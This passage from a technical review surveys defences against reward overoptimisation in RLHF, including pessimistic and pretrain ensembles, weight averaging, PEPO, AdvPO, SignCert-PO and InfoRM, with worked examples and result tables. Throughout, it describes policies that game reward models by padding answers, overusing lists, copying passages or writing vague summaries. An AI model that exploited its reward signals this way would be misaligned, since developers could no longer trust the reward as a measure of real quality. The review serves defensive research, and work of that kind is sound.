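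Coste and colleagues conclude that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation under best-of-n, and under PPO when combined with a small KL penalty. Their PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps, or 6,000 for the largest reward models, so a decline could still begin later. Their label noise also came from random flips, which ensembles handle well because the flips create no consistent preference in the reward models. Human errors often share a direction, such as favouring longer answers. A gold reward model trained on human preferences may even have the same bias, in which case exploiting it would appear as an improvement in the experiment.

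### Ensembles with different pretraining

Those five reward models all started from the same pretrained network, which may limit how much they disagree. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every size and task. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models with different pretraining seeds, while a fine-tune ensemble combines five that share a pretraining seed and differ only in fine-tuning.

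The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out preference pairs. For the largest models on a task of summarising Reddit posts, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences became clear when one of these models chose the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its choice. The average reward from the choosing model rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the chosen one. Models with the same pretraining seed but a different fine-tuning seed scored the chosen summaries at 2.63 on average, and models with a different pretraining seed scored them at 2.35. Changing the fine-tuning seed therefore removed about a tenth of the apparent gain, and changing the pretraining seed about a quarter.

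More diverse ensembles also chose better responses. The next table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the response chosen by best-of-n above one from the reference policy. All the ensembles have 3-billion-parameter members and use the mean.

| Task | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, n = 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant dialogues, n = 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

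The aggregation rule mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. For the pretrain ensemble on summaries, the mean reached 90.0%, the mean minus one standard deviation 89.5%, the median 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%. On this task, the more cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models. Coste and colleagues similarly found that the mean failed with small reward models and noisy labels, where individual errors are largest.

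Eisenstein and colleagues also trained policies by reinforcement learning with several KL penalties. A weaker penalty lets the policy move further, so a fall in the larger model's reward as the penalty weakens means that the policy has passed its peak. These are the results for Reddit summaries, again using the mean:

| Size of reward models | KL penalty | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
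|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With 770-million-parameter reward models, quality was still rising under the pretrain ensemble after it had begun to fall under the other two. With the smallest reward models, it fell in all three cases, though least under the pretrain ensemble. Diversity therefore delayed and softened the decline but did not prevent it. The table may also be too favourable, because the larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2 as the judge, without training it on those preferences, they found more cases in which quality fell as the policy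 moved away from the reference.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific exploits in the trained policies and found five that even pretrain ensembles did not prevent. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, but about 50% of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

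In each case, every member of the ensemble rewarded the exploit. The preference data already slightly favoured longer summaries and copying, and optimisation amplified both. These cases contradict the premise that reward models disagree wherever data is scarce. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same direction. They recommend measures that account for distance from the training data, which a single reward model can also provide.

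The worked example shows why a better combination rule would not help when the models share an error. Suppose Model 1 no longer makes its own mistake, but all four models overrate the padded answer by two points because of its length. The padded answer then scores 3.0, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.5. The mean is 2.75, the minimum 2.50 and the variance only 0.06, so the penalised reward at λ = 0.5 is 2.72. Under every rule, the padded answer now wins by at least 1.7 points. The scores would be the same if the models shared no error and the padded answer really were two points better. A rule that uses only the scores must give the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

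Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in general. They split each model's error into a part common to all models, c, and a part specific to that model, u. If the parts are independent, the average of J models has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u) / J,

while the expected disagreement is Var(u) · (J − 1) / J. Adding models shrinks only the second term of the error, and disagreement contains no information about the first. Disagreement can therefore be high when the average is accurate and low when it is badly wrong. This may help explain a result from 2022 that Afrin and Shihab recount, in which Gleave and Irving found that a reward model's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

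Correlated errors also reduce the value of each extra model. If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, J models reduce the error variance only as much as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab measured an effective number of about 1.5 for ensembles of four. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The true effective number may be higher, because they used another learned model to stand in for quality, and random noise in that model looks the same as an error shared by every model in the ensemble.

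A further test used five learned judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, written by a small language model. A perfect judge would have chosen a correct answer for 44 problems. Choosing by the judges' mean score gave correct answers for 12, choosing by their minimum score or by an uncertainty-penalised rule gave 13 each, and using the best single judge gave 9. The test was too small to show which rule is best, but it gives no reason to expect much from a more elaborate one.

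Averaging reward models has a theoretical guarantee, but only when the models share no systematic error. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) consider reward models drawn independently from a training process, with errors that average to zero on every response. They prove that a policy optimised against the mean of n such models approaches the quality of one optimised against the gold reward, and that the bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the errors do not average to zero, the same argument implies that adding models only brings the policy closer to the best one for quality plus the shared error. The paper leaves systematic biases to future work.

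*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit when training a language model on school maths problems. The reward came either from the model's own judgements of its answers or from those of an ensemble of models. The ensemble gave a smoother reward, and accuracy rose at first. With longer training, accuracy collapsed while the ensemble's reward kept rising, as also happened when the model judged itself. Because the problems have known answers, the measured decline does not depend on the quality of a gold reward model.

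### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of k reward models takes about k times the memory and computation of one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid this by averaging the models' weights to produce a single network. Averaging works here because the reward models start from the same pretrained network and stay close to it during fine-tuning, whereas averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually produces one that performs badly. Ramé and colleagues found that a weighted average of two such reward models is at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies.

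Weight averaging also treats features differently from score averaging. In a simplified two-layer model, Ramé and colleagues show that a feature learned in a fraction p of training runs receives a weight proportional to p when developers average scores, but to p² when they average weights. Switching from score averaging to weight averaging would lower the weight of a feature learned in 90% of runs from 0.9 to 0.81, and that of a feature learned in 20% of runs from 0.2 to 0.04. This suppresses quirks of individual runs, such as memorised label errors. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight under both methods, so the researchers warn that if every reward model relies on the length of a summary, the averaged one probably will too.

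They tested the method on Reddit summaries, with a large language model supplying the preference labels. A policy trained against the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one, according to the same labelling model. Averaging the weights of two reward models also worked better than averaging their scores, though they did not test larger score ensembles because of the cost. Quality still collapsed eventually during reinforcement learning. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise peak quality, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

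In exchange for these savings, the method loses the disagreement signal, since a single network gives a single score and leaves no variance to penalise. The method also requires shared pretraining, which rules out the pretrain ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. Other lightweight designs keep several scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that attach several output layers to one shared network, and others that give each member its own small set of added weights, known as LoRA adapters. According to this review, LoRA ensembles resist reward hacking better. However, their members still share a pretrained network and probably many of its errors.

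### A proof for pessimistic ensembles

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a direct alignment algorithm, needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy and uses β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) as the reward of a response. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proves that a pessimistic ensemble can protect this kind of training from over-optimization.

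The PEPO method divides the preference pairs into L subsets with no overlap and trains a separate policy on each. A change to the DPO loss slightly reduces the reward gap that each policy learns from the same preferences. PEPO then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any policy assigns to it, after a correction for each prompt. Suppose three policies give a padded answer probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.02, and a concise answer 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Ignoring the correction, the lowest values are 0.02 and 0.30, so the concise answer becomes 15 times as likely as the padded one.

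The theorem compares PEPO's policy with any other policy π*. With probability at least 1 − δ, PEPO's shortfall on the KL-penalised true reward is at most of the order of

√(C* · e^R · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ) / N),

where N is the number of preference pairs, |X| the number of prompts, |A| the number of possible responses and R the maximum true reward. The formula omits some smaller factors. C* measures how well the data covers the responses that π* gives. If π* always gives one particular response, which makes up 10% of the responses in the data, C* is 10. If the response makes up 0.1%, C* is 1,000. PEPO can therefore compete with any policy whose responses the data covers well. The corresponding bound for ordinary DPO depends on the policy that the data covers worst, so it can fail because of responses that no good policy would give.

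The proof covers only a tabular setting, in which the prompts and responses are finite and the method learns about each one separately. It also needs at least 3.5 · log(|X| · |A|² / δ) policies. For 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible responses each, and δ = 0.05, that means 84 policies, and the bound is not useful until N exceeds a billion. Real language models have far more possible responses.

The theorem also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, so all errors come from chance in the labels, and separate subsets keep the policies' errors from coinciding systematically. In the tabular setting, the policies cannot extrapolate from one response to another, so they cannot share extrapolation errors. These assumptions exclude the shared errors that caused the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues to fail. If labellers consistently overrate padding, padding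 counts as part of the true reward under the theorem.

Barla and colleagues nevertheless found that small ensembles worked well on real language models, using three policies for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for 7-billion-parameter models. They measured how often each trained policy beat its starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0. Under ordinary DPO, this win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply, whereas under PEPO it rose and levelled off. At its best epoch, PEPO reached 76.1% on Llama and 87.2% on Mistral. The strongest alternative, χ²PO, reached 70.7% and 82.8%, but its guarantee requires knowing the distribution that produced the responses in the data.

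Larger ensembles did worse on the 7-billion-parameter models because each policy had fewer pairs to learn from. Coste and colleagues avoided this problem by training every ensemble member on all the data, but this made the members' errors less independent. The main experiments also applied the minimum to one token at a time, a faster approximation that the theorem does not cover. PEPO must run every policy to generate a response, and it does not produce a single network that a developer could train further.

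## Estimating uncertainty from a single reward model

Ensembles multiply the compute needed to score responses, even when LoRA adapters save memory. A developer with a fixed compute budget must therefore choose between several small reward models and one large one, which usually withstands more optimisation. Some methods avoid this choice by estimating how reliable a score is from a single reward model.

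### Distance from the training data

A reward model first turns a prompt and a response into an embedding e, a list of d numbers. Its linear head then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the reward. Pretraining on large amounts of text shapes the embedding, whereas only the preference data determines the weights. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) therefore expect the weights to be less reliable than the embedding, and they estimate how well the preference data determines the weights for a given response.

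They summarise the data in a d × d matrix,

M = λI + Σ e·eᵀ,

where the sum covers every chosen and rejected response, and the small term λI ensures that M has an inverse. The uncertainty of a score is then

U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where b sets the confidence level. U is small when many training responses have embeddings that point in the same direction as e.

Suppose the embedding has only two numbers. The first measures how directly a response answers the question, and the second measures how far its length is from typical. The training responses vary widely in the first and little in the second, so M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With b = 1, U is √(e₁²/100 + e₂²/4).

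| Response | Embedding | U |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | (1, 0) | 0.10 |
| Longer answer | (1, 1) | 0.51 |
| Extremely long answer | (1, 6) | 3.00 |

A developer can compute M⁻¹ once, before the policy starts training. Estimating the uncertainty for each new response then takes only about d² multiplications and no extra pass through a network.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the error of a score is with high probability at most U plus a constant. The constant accounts for the part of true quality that no weighting of the embedding can express. The method ignores this constant because it is the same for every response.

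This estimate fills one gap that ensembles leave, because U is high for an extremely long answer even if every member of an ensemble would overrate it. But U depends only on where the training responses lie, and not on whether their labels were right. If the data contains many answers of 280 words and labellers consistently overrated them, an answer padded to 280 words gets a high score and a low U. (InfoRM, a reward model with an information bottleneck, measures distance in a compressed representation instead.)

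The matrix can also make a weight look more reliable than it is. Preference pairs provide information only about differences between two responses to the same prompt. If the two responses in every pair were equally long, the data would contain no information about the weight on length. But U would still be small for long responses if some prompts had long responses and others had short ones.

To test the estimate, Zhang and colleagues labeled data with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model, trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on it, and then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the proxy with PPO. They sampled the policy's responses every ten steps on assistant dialogues and Reddit summaries. On both tasks, U rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are slightly larger than the proxy, tracked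 the gap less closely. On summaries, the disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, and adding two more models did not help.

### The worst reward in a confidence region

Zhang and colleagues argue that subtracting U from each score, as pessimistic ensembles do with their variance, is too cautious, because it assumes the worst possible weights for each response separately, and no single set of weights could be the worst for all of them. Their method, AdvPO, searches a confidence region around the learned weights for the set that gives the policy's responses the lowest average reward relative to reference responses, and trains the policy against that set. The reference responses can be good answers from annotators or samples from the supervised fine-tuned model.

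This minimum has a closed form, so training needs no search over weights. The average reward falls by

b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

where g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the reference responses average (1, 0), and the policy gives long answers at (1, 2) half the time and terse ones at (1, −2) the other half. Subtracting U would lower every response's reward by about one point. AdvPO subtracts nothing, because the policy's responses also average (1, 0), which makes g zero. Any error in the weight on length would shift the rewards of the long and terse answers by equal and opposite amounts, leaving the average reward unchanged. If the policy gave only long answers, g would be (0, 2) and the penalty would be one point.

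The cancellation relies on true quality being linear in the embedding. If very long and very terse answers are both bad, no single weight on length can represent that, and AdvPO fails to detect either problem.

In the experiments with a gold reward model, PPO's gold reward rose and then fell on both tasks, while AdvPO's stayed high and its policy stayed closer to the reference policy. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies in pairs. They combined GPT-4's judgements with human labels because GPT-4's judgements depended on the order of the two answers.

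| AdvPO compared with | Dialogues: win / tie / loss (%) | Summaries: win / tie / loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| PPO with U subtracted from each score | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| PPO with an ensemble penalty (three 3-billion-parameter models) | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

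AdvPO won every comparison, but the reference responses account for much of its lead on summaries. Its lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO uses them too. In PPO, the reference responses only subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each prompt, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so they probably help by making training steadier.

A later test of AdvPO gave mixed results. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained policies on Reddit summaries and measured how often a gold reward model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, AdvPO raised this win rate from 21.0% under plain Dr. GRPO to 47.0%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it lowered the win rate from 66.9% to 58.1%. Plain training already worked well for the Qwen2.5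 model, so AdvPO's pessimism may have done more harm than good.

### Prediction error in best-of-n sampling

AdvPO needs the reward model's training data to compute M, and a developer who uses someone else's reward model may not have it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of a response at one layer, using ordinary responses from the language model. The network is inaccurate on responses unlike these, so its squared error can serve as a penalty. Yu and colleagues subtract this error from the reward and call the result caution, whereas some exploration methods in reinforcement learning add such an error to attract an agent to unfamiliar situations.

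The predictor must not be too accurate. Larger predictors cut the average error from about 0.25 to 0.13 but led to slightly worse choices, because they also learned to reproduce the representations of unusual responses.

In the main test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated up to 512 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When the reward model alone chose among the answers, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy with 512 answers was 81.1%. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long and wrong and ignored the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place.

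Most of this gain came from choosing typical answers, since the penalty alone reached 80.3%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a harder set of problems from outside mathematics, adding the reward score to the penalty halved accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%. The reward model alone reached 1.7%. Choosing typical answers helps when a model's usual answer is often correct, but it would work poorly on tasks where the best response is unusual.

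Best-of-n sampling is also a mild test. Its KL divergence at n = 512 is only 5.2 nats, and the language model never trains against the penalty. A policy trained with reinforcement learning could learn to write responses that have low prediction error but that the reward model overrates.

### Reliability weights in GRPO

Under GRPO, a developer can also use uncertainty to adjust the advantages instead of the rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the advantages of responses with uncertain scores. Its method, UARM, trains the reward model on numerical ratings to predict several quantiles of the rating a response might receive, and uses the median as the reward. Conformal calibration then uses held-out ratings to choose how many neighbouring quantiles an interval must span to contain the actual rating 90% of the time.

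UARM treats a wide interval as a noisy measurement. It converts the width into a noise variance n² and multiplies the response's advantage by

s² / (s² + n²),

where s² is the variance of the group's rewards minus their average noise variance. It also divides by s instead of the group's full standard deviation.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a good response 8 points and a verbose one 20, and the group's mean is 9. GRPO therefore assigns the good response an advantage of −0.15 and the verbose one 1.66. UARM reduces the verbose response's advantage but leaves the good response's negative, because it still measures both from the mean of 9. Suppose the verbose response has a noise variance of 160 and the others almost none. Then s² falls from about 44 to 4, and the verbose response's advantage drops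 to 0.13. The good response's advantage becomes −0.5, so training suppresses it more than three times as strongly as under GRPO. Leaving uncertain scores out of the mean would avoid this.

The evidence for UARM covers only how well it predicts ratings. On the half of the HelpSteer test responses with the narrowest intervals, its scores explained 54.3% of the variance in ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best alternatives and 35.7% for a standard reward model on a random half. Pan and colleagues also claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but they report no reinforcement learning experiment. The 90% guarantee holds only if new responses resemble the held-out ones, so it weakens as the policy's responses become less like them.

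Ono and colleagues focus on the sign of the advantage, since a wrong sign makes training reinforce a response that it should suppress. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the weights of the reward model's linear head would have to move to flip the sign:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where A is the response's advantage, h its embedding and h̄ the average embedding of its group. The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the change in weights that the developer wants to guard against.

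For example, two responses might each have an advantage of 0.5, with one at distance 1 from the group's average embedding and the other at distance 10. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.8 and −1, so the advantages become 0.4 and −0.5. Training still reinforces the first response but suppresses the second. The method sets ε separately for each batch to reverse the updates for a chosen share of responses, 40% in some of the experiments. The reversal also gives a positive advantage to an unusual response with a slightly below-average score, which is hard to justify as caution.

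On summaries with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, SignCert-PO had a win rate of 60.0%, compared with 21.0% for plain Dr. GRPO and 47.0% for AdvPO, with almost no extra computation. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's responses stayed around 60%, whereas under Dr. GRPO it fell towards chance level (50%). With the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SignCert-PO made no difference (66.0% against 66.9%).

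SignCert-PO does not need the reward model's training data, so it measures how unusual a response is within its group rather than how far it lies from that data. If every response in a group is padded, none of them stands out for its padding. The method also needs a large enough KL penalty. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its gold win rate, which a developer without a gold reward model could not do.

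### Every true reward with a given correlation

All these methods try to identify which scores are less trustworthy, and they fail when a wrong score looks reliable. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead assumes only that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation ρ across the reference policy's responses, and trains the policy to do well under the worst true reward with that correlation.

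Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The true reward then equals

ρ · proxy reward + √(1 − ρ²) · remainder,

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the proxy reward and otherwise arbitrary. If G is the policy's average proxy reward, the lowest possible average true reward is

ρ·G − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. It measures how much the policy has changed response probabilities. Subtracting G² removes the part of the change that raises the proxy reward, which the first term already counts. The worst remainder assigns low values to whatever else the policy has made more common.

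The reference policy scores zero on this scale, so the formula guarantees an improvement only if χ² is below G²/(1 − ρ²). Suppose ρ = 0.4 and the policy has gained two standard deviations of proxy reward. The guarantee then requires χ² to be below 4.8. KL divergence never exceeds log(1 + χ²), so the policy must be within 1.8 nats of the reference. Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further than that, so the guarantee usually doesn't apply.

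Liu and colleagues tested the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. They compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. The worst-case reward rose from −1.84 under ORPO to −0.10 under the new method, still slightly below the reference policy. The gold reward was 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.51 for ORPO and 16.32 for the new method, so the extra protection reduced the gain over the reference policy by about a third. An ensemble that averaged five proxies reached 16.12.

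This approach covers errors that every member of an ensemble would share, because it allows for any error consistent with ρ. But it also discourages improvements, much as a KL penalty does, and it needs a value for ρ, which developers rarely know. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept 0.4 because it gave the best worst-case reward.

### Conservative training before the online stage

*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward model is less reliable on the policy's responses at the start of online training if the policy was first trained offline with a high β, for example with DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs. A developer might expect the opposite and use a high β to avoid the complications above by starting online training from a cautious policy.

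One study used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. It then trained each version online on GSM8K problems, using the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the proxy reward, and tracked accuracy. To measure exploitation, the study divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the second from the first, and added up the positive differences over the run. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively, so the most conservative starting policy (β = 2.38) had the most measured exploitation.

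Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β narrows the range of the policy's responses, that the reward models disagree more about this narrow range, and that online training exploits the disagreement. Disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. But entropy, which measures how varied a policy's output is, was almost identical across the three starting policies (0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative policy's entropy rose slightly during online training. The paper's appendix also derives that entropy increases with β, which contradicts the proposed mechanism.

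The measure of exploitation is also fragile. The difference between proxy reward and accuracy was negative for most of training, and at the lowest β it reached about −3 million. A value that extreme suggests the starting proxy reward was close to zero, so dividing by it inflated small changes. Adding up only the positive values hides these swings. The paper reports one result for each β, with no repeated runs, and three unrelated numbers would fall in increasing order one time in six. The strength of the online KL penalty also depended on β, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of offline training.

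Even if this result were solid, it would be evidence against using a conservative starting policy as a substitute for a disagreement penalty during online training, not against AdvPO or pessimistic ensembles. The online stage used the plain mean of the three reward models and subtracted nothing for disagreement, although Sahoo and colleagues blame disagreement for the exploitation. A penalty during online training would have acted on that disagreement directly.

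## Compressing what the reward model can use: InfoRM

InfoRM limits the features a reward model can use, whereas uncertainty penalties only discount some of its scores. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute much of overoptimisation to reward models that rely on details irrelevant to human preference. They therefore train the reward model to keep only as much information about a response as it needs to predict people's choices.

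### The information bottleneck

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If two responses are equally likely to be preferred, the uncertainty about the preference label is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If people choose the longer response 60% of the time, knowing which one is longer removes 0.02 nats. If they choose the longer one 73% of the time, knowing this removes 0.11 nats.

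InfoRM inserts a short list of numbers, S, between the response X and its score. With Y for the preference label, training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y).

The first term is the information that S contains about the label. The second is the information that S contains about the response beyond what the label provides. The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that extra information and is unrelated to the KL penalty on the policy.

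Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for long texts, so Miao and colleagues maximise a lower bound on the objective:

1. A language model reads the prompt and response. An added layer, the encoder, outputs a mean m and a standard deviation v for each number in S.
2. Random noise turns these into a sample, s = m + v·ε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1).
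3. A small network g, the decoder, converts the sample into a score, and the usual Bradley–Terry loss compares the scores of the chosen and rejected responses.
4. A penalty pulls the distribution of each number towards the standard normal. It is the KL divergence between the two, ½(m² + v² − 1 − log v²).

For each preference pair, training therefore maximises

log σ(g(s_chosen) − g(s_rejected)) − β · (KL_chosen + KL_rejected),

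where each KL term adds up the penalties for all the numbers in S.

A number with m = 0 and v = 1 incurs no penalty, but it is pure noise, with no information about the response. Moving its mean to 2 raises the penalty to 2 nats, and also shrinking its standard deviation to 0.1 raises it to 3.8. A distinction between responses is worth encoding only if it lowers the preference loss by more than β times the penalty it adds. The lower bound applies this penalty to all information about the response, including information that predicts the label.

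The formula also limits how much information S can contain. An encoder that outputs only noise has no KL penalty and a preference loss of log 2 per pair. A reward model with a lower total loss must have an average KL divergence below log 2/β per pair. At β = 0.1, that is 6.9 nats per pair, or 5 bits per response. At β = 0.001, the limit is 500 bits per response.

If β is too small, the result is close to an ordinary reward model, but if it is too large, the encoder does best by outputting only noise, which makes the scores meaningless. Miao and colleagues tried β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and lists of 32, 64 and 128 numbers. The best results came from β = 0.1 with 128 numbers. Since both were the largest values tried, larger ones might work better.

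### Results with simulated and human preferences

The simulation followed the set-up of Coste and colleagues. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled 20,000 pairs of responses. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels.

When PPO optimised a policy against a standard 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward fell late in training, and label noise made the fall worse. With InfoRM, both rewards were still rising when training ended, with or without noise. InfoRM therefore delayed the peak, but the experiment does not show by how much. A KL penalty on the policy also made training with the standard reward model more stable, but penalties above 0.001 reduced the final gold reward, and InfoRM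 did better than the standard model at every penalty strength tested.

Random label errors may be an easy test for InfoRM, as they were for ensembles. A reward model can fit a randomly flipped label only by recognising the particular response, and the noise in S makes individual responses harder to recognise. The simulation also included training the policy on prompts from Flan, a collection of tasks absent from the reward model's training data. On these prompts, the standard reward model led to much lower gold reward, while InfoRM's results stayed fairly stable.

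In their experiments with human preferences, Miao and colleagues used Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, as the policy. They trained the dialogue reward models on Anthropic's data of human comparisons between responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. GPT-4 then compared the final policies' responses, judging each pair in both orders. The table gives InfoRM's lead, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

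| InfoRM compared with | Helpful dialogues | Harmless dialogues | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 42.5 | 40.9 | 21.6 | 58.8 |
| Standard with KL penalty | 29.5 | 32.9 | 12.2 | 58.8 |
| Variance-penalised ensemble | 19.3 | 33.4 | 12.4 | 50.9 |
| WARM (averaged weights) | 15.6 | 37.1 | 1.1 | 44.8 |

InfoRM's lead was largest on summaries. On AlpacaFarm, whose prompts come from outside the dialogue training data, it was almost level with WARM. InfoRM also combines well with ensembling. An ensemble of InfoRM reward models beat an ordinary ensemble on helpful dialogues by 48.7% to 15.6%.

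The bottleneck made little difference to accuracy on familiar data. On held-out helpful dialogues, InfoRM matched human preferences 73.7% of the time and the standard reward model 73.6%. On TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, InfoRM scored 46.9% and the standard model 40.6%.

Other researchers have had mixed results with InfoRM. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward models on 40,000 pairs. InfoRM scored 71.2% on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, against 64.5% for the standard loss. But *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, found almost no difference on unfamiliar dialogue data (59.8% against 59.7%).

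### Exploits as outliers

Compression may also make exploits easier to detect. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, asked GPT-4 to flag responses that showed common signs of reward hacking, such as excessive caution, irrelevance or repetition. The flagged responses lay far from the reference policy's responses in InfoRM's representation. But in a standard reward model's representation, an outlier was not reliably an exploit.

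The researchers measure this separation by the Mahalanobis distance,

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the reference policy's responses in the representation and Σ their covariance matrix. The formula measures each departure relative to how much the reference responses vary in that direction. For example, let S contain two uncorrelated numbers that average zero across the reference responses, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2.

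| Response | s | Ordinary distance from the mean | D | Chance that a reference response lies at least this far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 14% |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 5 | 0.0004% |

Response B is closer to the mean by ordinary distance but much more unusual, because the reference responses hardly vary in the second number. In the experiments, D clearly separated exploits from normal responses, while ordinary and cosine distance failed to separate them.

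During training, the policy receives r − γ·D(s), where r is the proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With a linear decoder, a response at distance D could score above the reference average by at most D times the standard deviation of the reference policy's rewards. Moving away from the average would therefore always lower the penalized reward if γ exceeded that standard deviation, but with a smaller γ, moving in the most rewarding direction would raise it at any distance. InfoRM's decoder is not linear, so the transition between these cases should be less abrupt, but γ still has to suit the scale of the rewards.

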